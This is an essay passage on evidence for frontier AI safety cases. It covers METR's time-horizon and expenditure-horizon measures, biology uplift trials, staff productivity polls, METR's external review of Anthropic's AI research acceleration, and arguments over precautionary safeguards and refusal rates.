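The new suite also includes tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can again point to tasks their models fail at, but the evidence of failure is now the judgement of METR's researchers.

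In cybersecurity, ready-made puzzles quickly stopped being useful as tests. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, as saying that his company's agents beat every public benchmark within four weeks. Slater sells an alternative to such tests, but his account fits the general pattern. US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for testing leading models. Outsiders won't be able to check the classified tests, just as they can't check FrontierMath's private problems.

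Models can reach the ceiling on realistic exercises too. One of Reflection's biology exercises has only ten DNA-design tasks, and an agent gets software tools and up to two and a half hours for each. Three of the 13 models passed every attempt that counted, and 11 solved every task at least once.

In a second exercise, Beam averaged 27.9% over all attempts, but 51.6% when Reflection took the best of three attempts at each task. Labs should give more weight to the higher figure in safety decisions, since someone with bad intentions can try again. But that person would have to recognise the best attempt, which may take expertise they lack.

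METR has also tried a measure that doesn't depend on passing or failing. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement for the same money. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people spent about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. The six models had horizons between $0 and $3,300, so above a few thousand dollars people achieved more for the same money. The measure has no built-in maximum, but the figures cover a single project, and METR based the human cost on one model's estimates and interviews with two contributors.

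### Does the model help people do it?

A model that answers virology questions well may still be little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. An uplift trial tests whether a model helps by comparing people who have it with people who don't.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on virus research. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques.

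Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had chosen models that did well on biology benchmarks, so those benchmarks were a poor guide to what novices could achieve with the models. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

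The models may still have helped, since participants who had them got further in most of the steps. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that having a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A safety case has to allow for the top of that range. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. It would have needed about 630 participants to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

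Such trials are also slow. This one ended in August 2025 and appeared in February 2026, by which time developers had released stronger models.

Reflection's trial for Beam was faster and much weaker. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for a dangerous biological task. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open model. An expert graded the plans. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, which accounts for most of the gap between the group averages of 6.6 for Kimi and 0.4 for Beam.

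Reflection acknowledges the small sample but still concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support this conclusion, because it had no comparison group working without a model. Ten people are also too few to rule out rare successes. Even if a quarter of all novices could write a good plan with Beam, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the ten did.

### Staff surveys and internal records

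For one kind of risk, AI that speeds up AI research, developers can study their own staff. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic reaches its threshold for this risk when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its internal development more closely. In an August 2026 risk report, the company said it didn't believe it had reached the threshold.

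Informal polls gave a much higher figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reviewed the polls and considered them very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't add up to the same gain for a company. If half of a researcher's work goes 12 times as fast and the other half doesn't change, their work overall goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

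Records of completed work are better evidence than opinions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code.

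These figures put the 50% horizon for OpenAI's everyday research at a few hours, far short of METR's estimate of a working week. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do in real work. That is probably true of unsupervised work inside these companies today, since real tasks depend on context that METR's tasks leave out. But the internal figures depend on which tasks staff hand over and how the company defines success. They also measure ordinary use, while a safety case must cover what a model could do for someone who worked hard to get the most out of it.

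### Letting outsiders in

Anthropic invited METR to check its claim about the threshold. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's researchers studied internal data, including the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

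Including unreleased models raised METR's estimate of the speed-up. Anthropic had published lower estimates in its system cards, the reports that accompany each new model. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Infobae gives 1.7 for the later Haiku 5.5 card and 1.9 for METR's calculation on the same kind of index. METR says its figure is higher because it includes newer models, a correction that outsiders could not have made using only public models.

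METR's result still depends on benchmarks, because the index combines scores on tasks that are easy to verify. According to Infobae, METR warns that the result may overstate the real improvement.

Readers also can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the report, and METR says this removed most of the evidence it found most useful. In a defence reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that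 METR takes donations and no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to models. An evaluator that depends on a company's invitation may hesitate to criticise it harshly, even if the company doesn't pay it.

Even with this unusual access, METR's range runs from well below Anthropic's threshold to well above it. Ajeya Cotra, who proposed sandwiching and now works at METR, wrote that, on her reading of her colleagues' report, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

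### When a developer can't rule an ability out

If the evidence doesn't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, the decision depends on what the developer does by default. OpenAI has applied stricter safeguards to models when it could not rule out that they had a dangerous ability. Under the same rule, Anthropic would have to treat its research threshold as crossed, because METR's range includes a doubling.

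Reflection instead asks by default whether a new model adds materially to the risk from comparable open models. On that basis it rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", although Beam had the highest score of all 13 models on the pathogen test. The argument for this approach is sensible, since withholding a model does little good if anyone can download an equally capable one. But each release raises the level of risk that the next model is compared against, so ten developers could together add a large amount of risk even if each one's addition was immaterial.

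Precaution is also harder for Reflection. A company that runs its model on its own computers can add filters, watch for misuse or restrict access after release. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't do any of this, so a precautionary rating might mean not releasing the model at all.

The main objection to precaution is that it replaces measurement with the company's judgement. There is no fixed standard for when a company should say "We can't rule it out". One company might say it after a single worrying result, while another might keep testing until it found reason for confidence. A company could also use the phrase to justify restrictions that suit it commercially, and outsiders would have no test score to check the claim against.

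Tests always depended on judgement, however. Someone had to choose the tasks, the expert baseline and the pass mark, and the audits show how often the answer key was wrong as well. A test that every model passes gives no information about whether the next one is dangerous, so a company that keeps citing it is still using its judgement, only less openly. Unnecessary safeguards inconvenience legitimate users, but the company can relax them later, while a dangerous release may be impossible to undo.

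Precaution also changes what the developer has to measure. If the model may have the ability, the safety case has to show that the safeguards work. This is often easier to check, because a grader needs less expertise to see that a model has refused a request than to judge whether its answer would have worked. On a SecureBio test of refusals, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, the second-highest rate of the 13 models, and answered 97.2% of harmless ones. The test still separates models clearly, since ten of the others refused 35.9% or less of the high-risk requests. But Beam still failed to refuse more than a third of them, even without any attempt to trick it.

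The objection is strongest when a company uses its judgement to relax safeguards or to declare that a threshold hasn't been crossed. In those cases, the company should state in advance what result would change its mind and let an outsider see the data. Anthropic did much of this by defining a threshold and involving METR. But its definition gives no rule for cases where the best estimate is almost exactly 2 and the range runs from 1.3 to 3.
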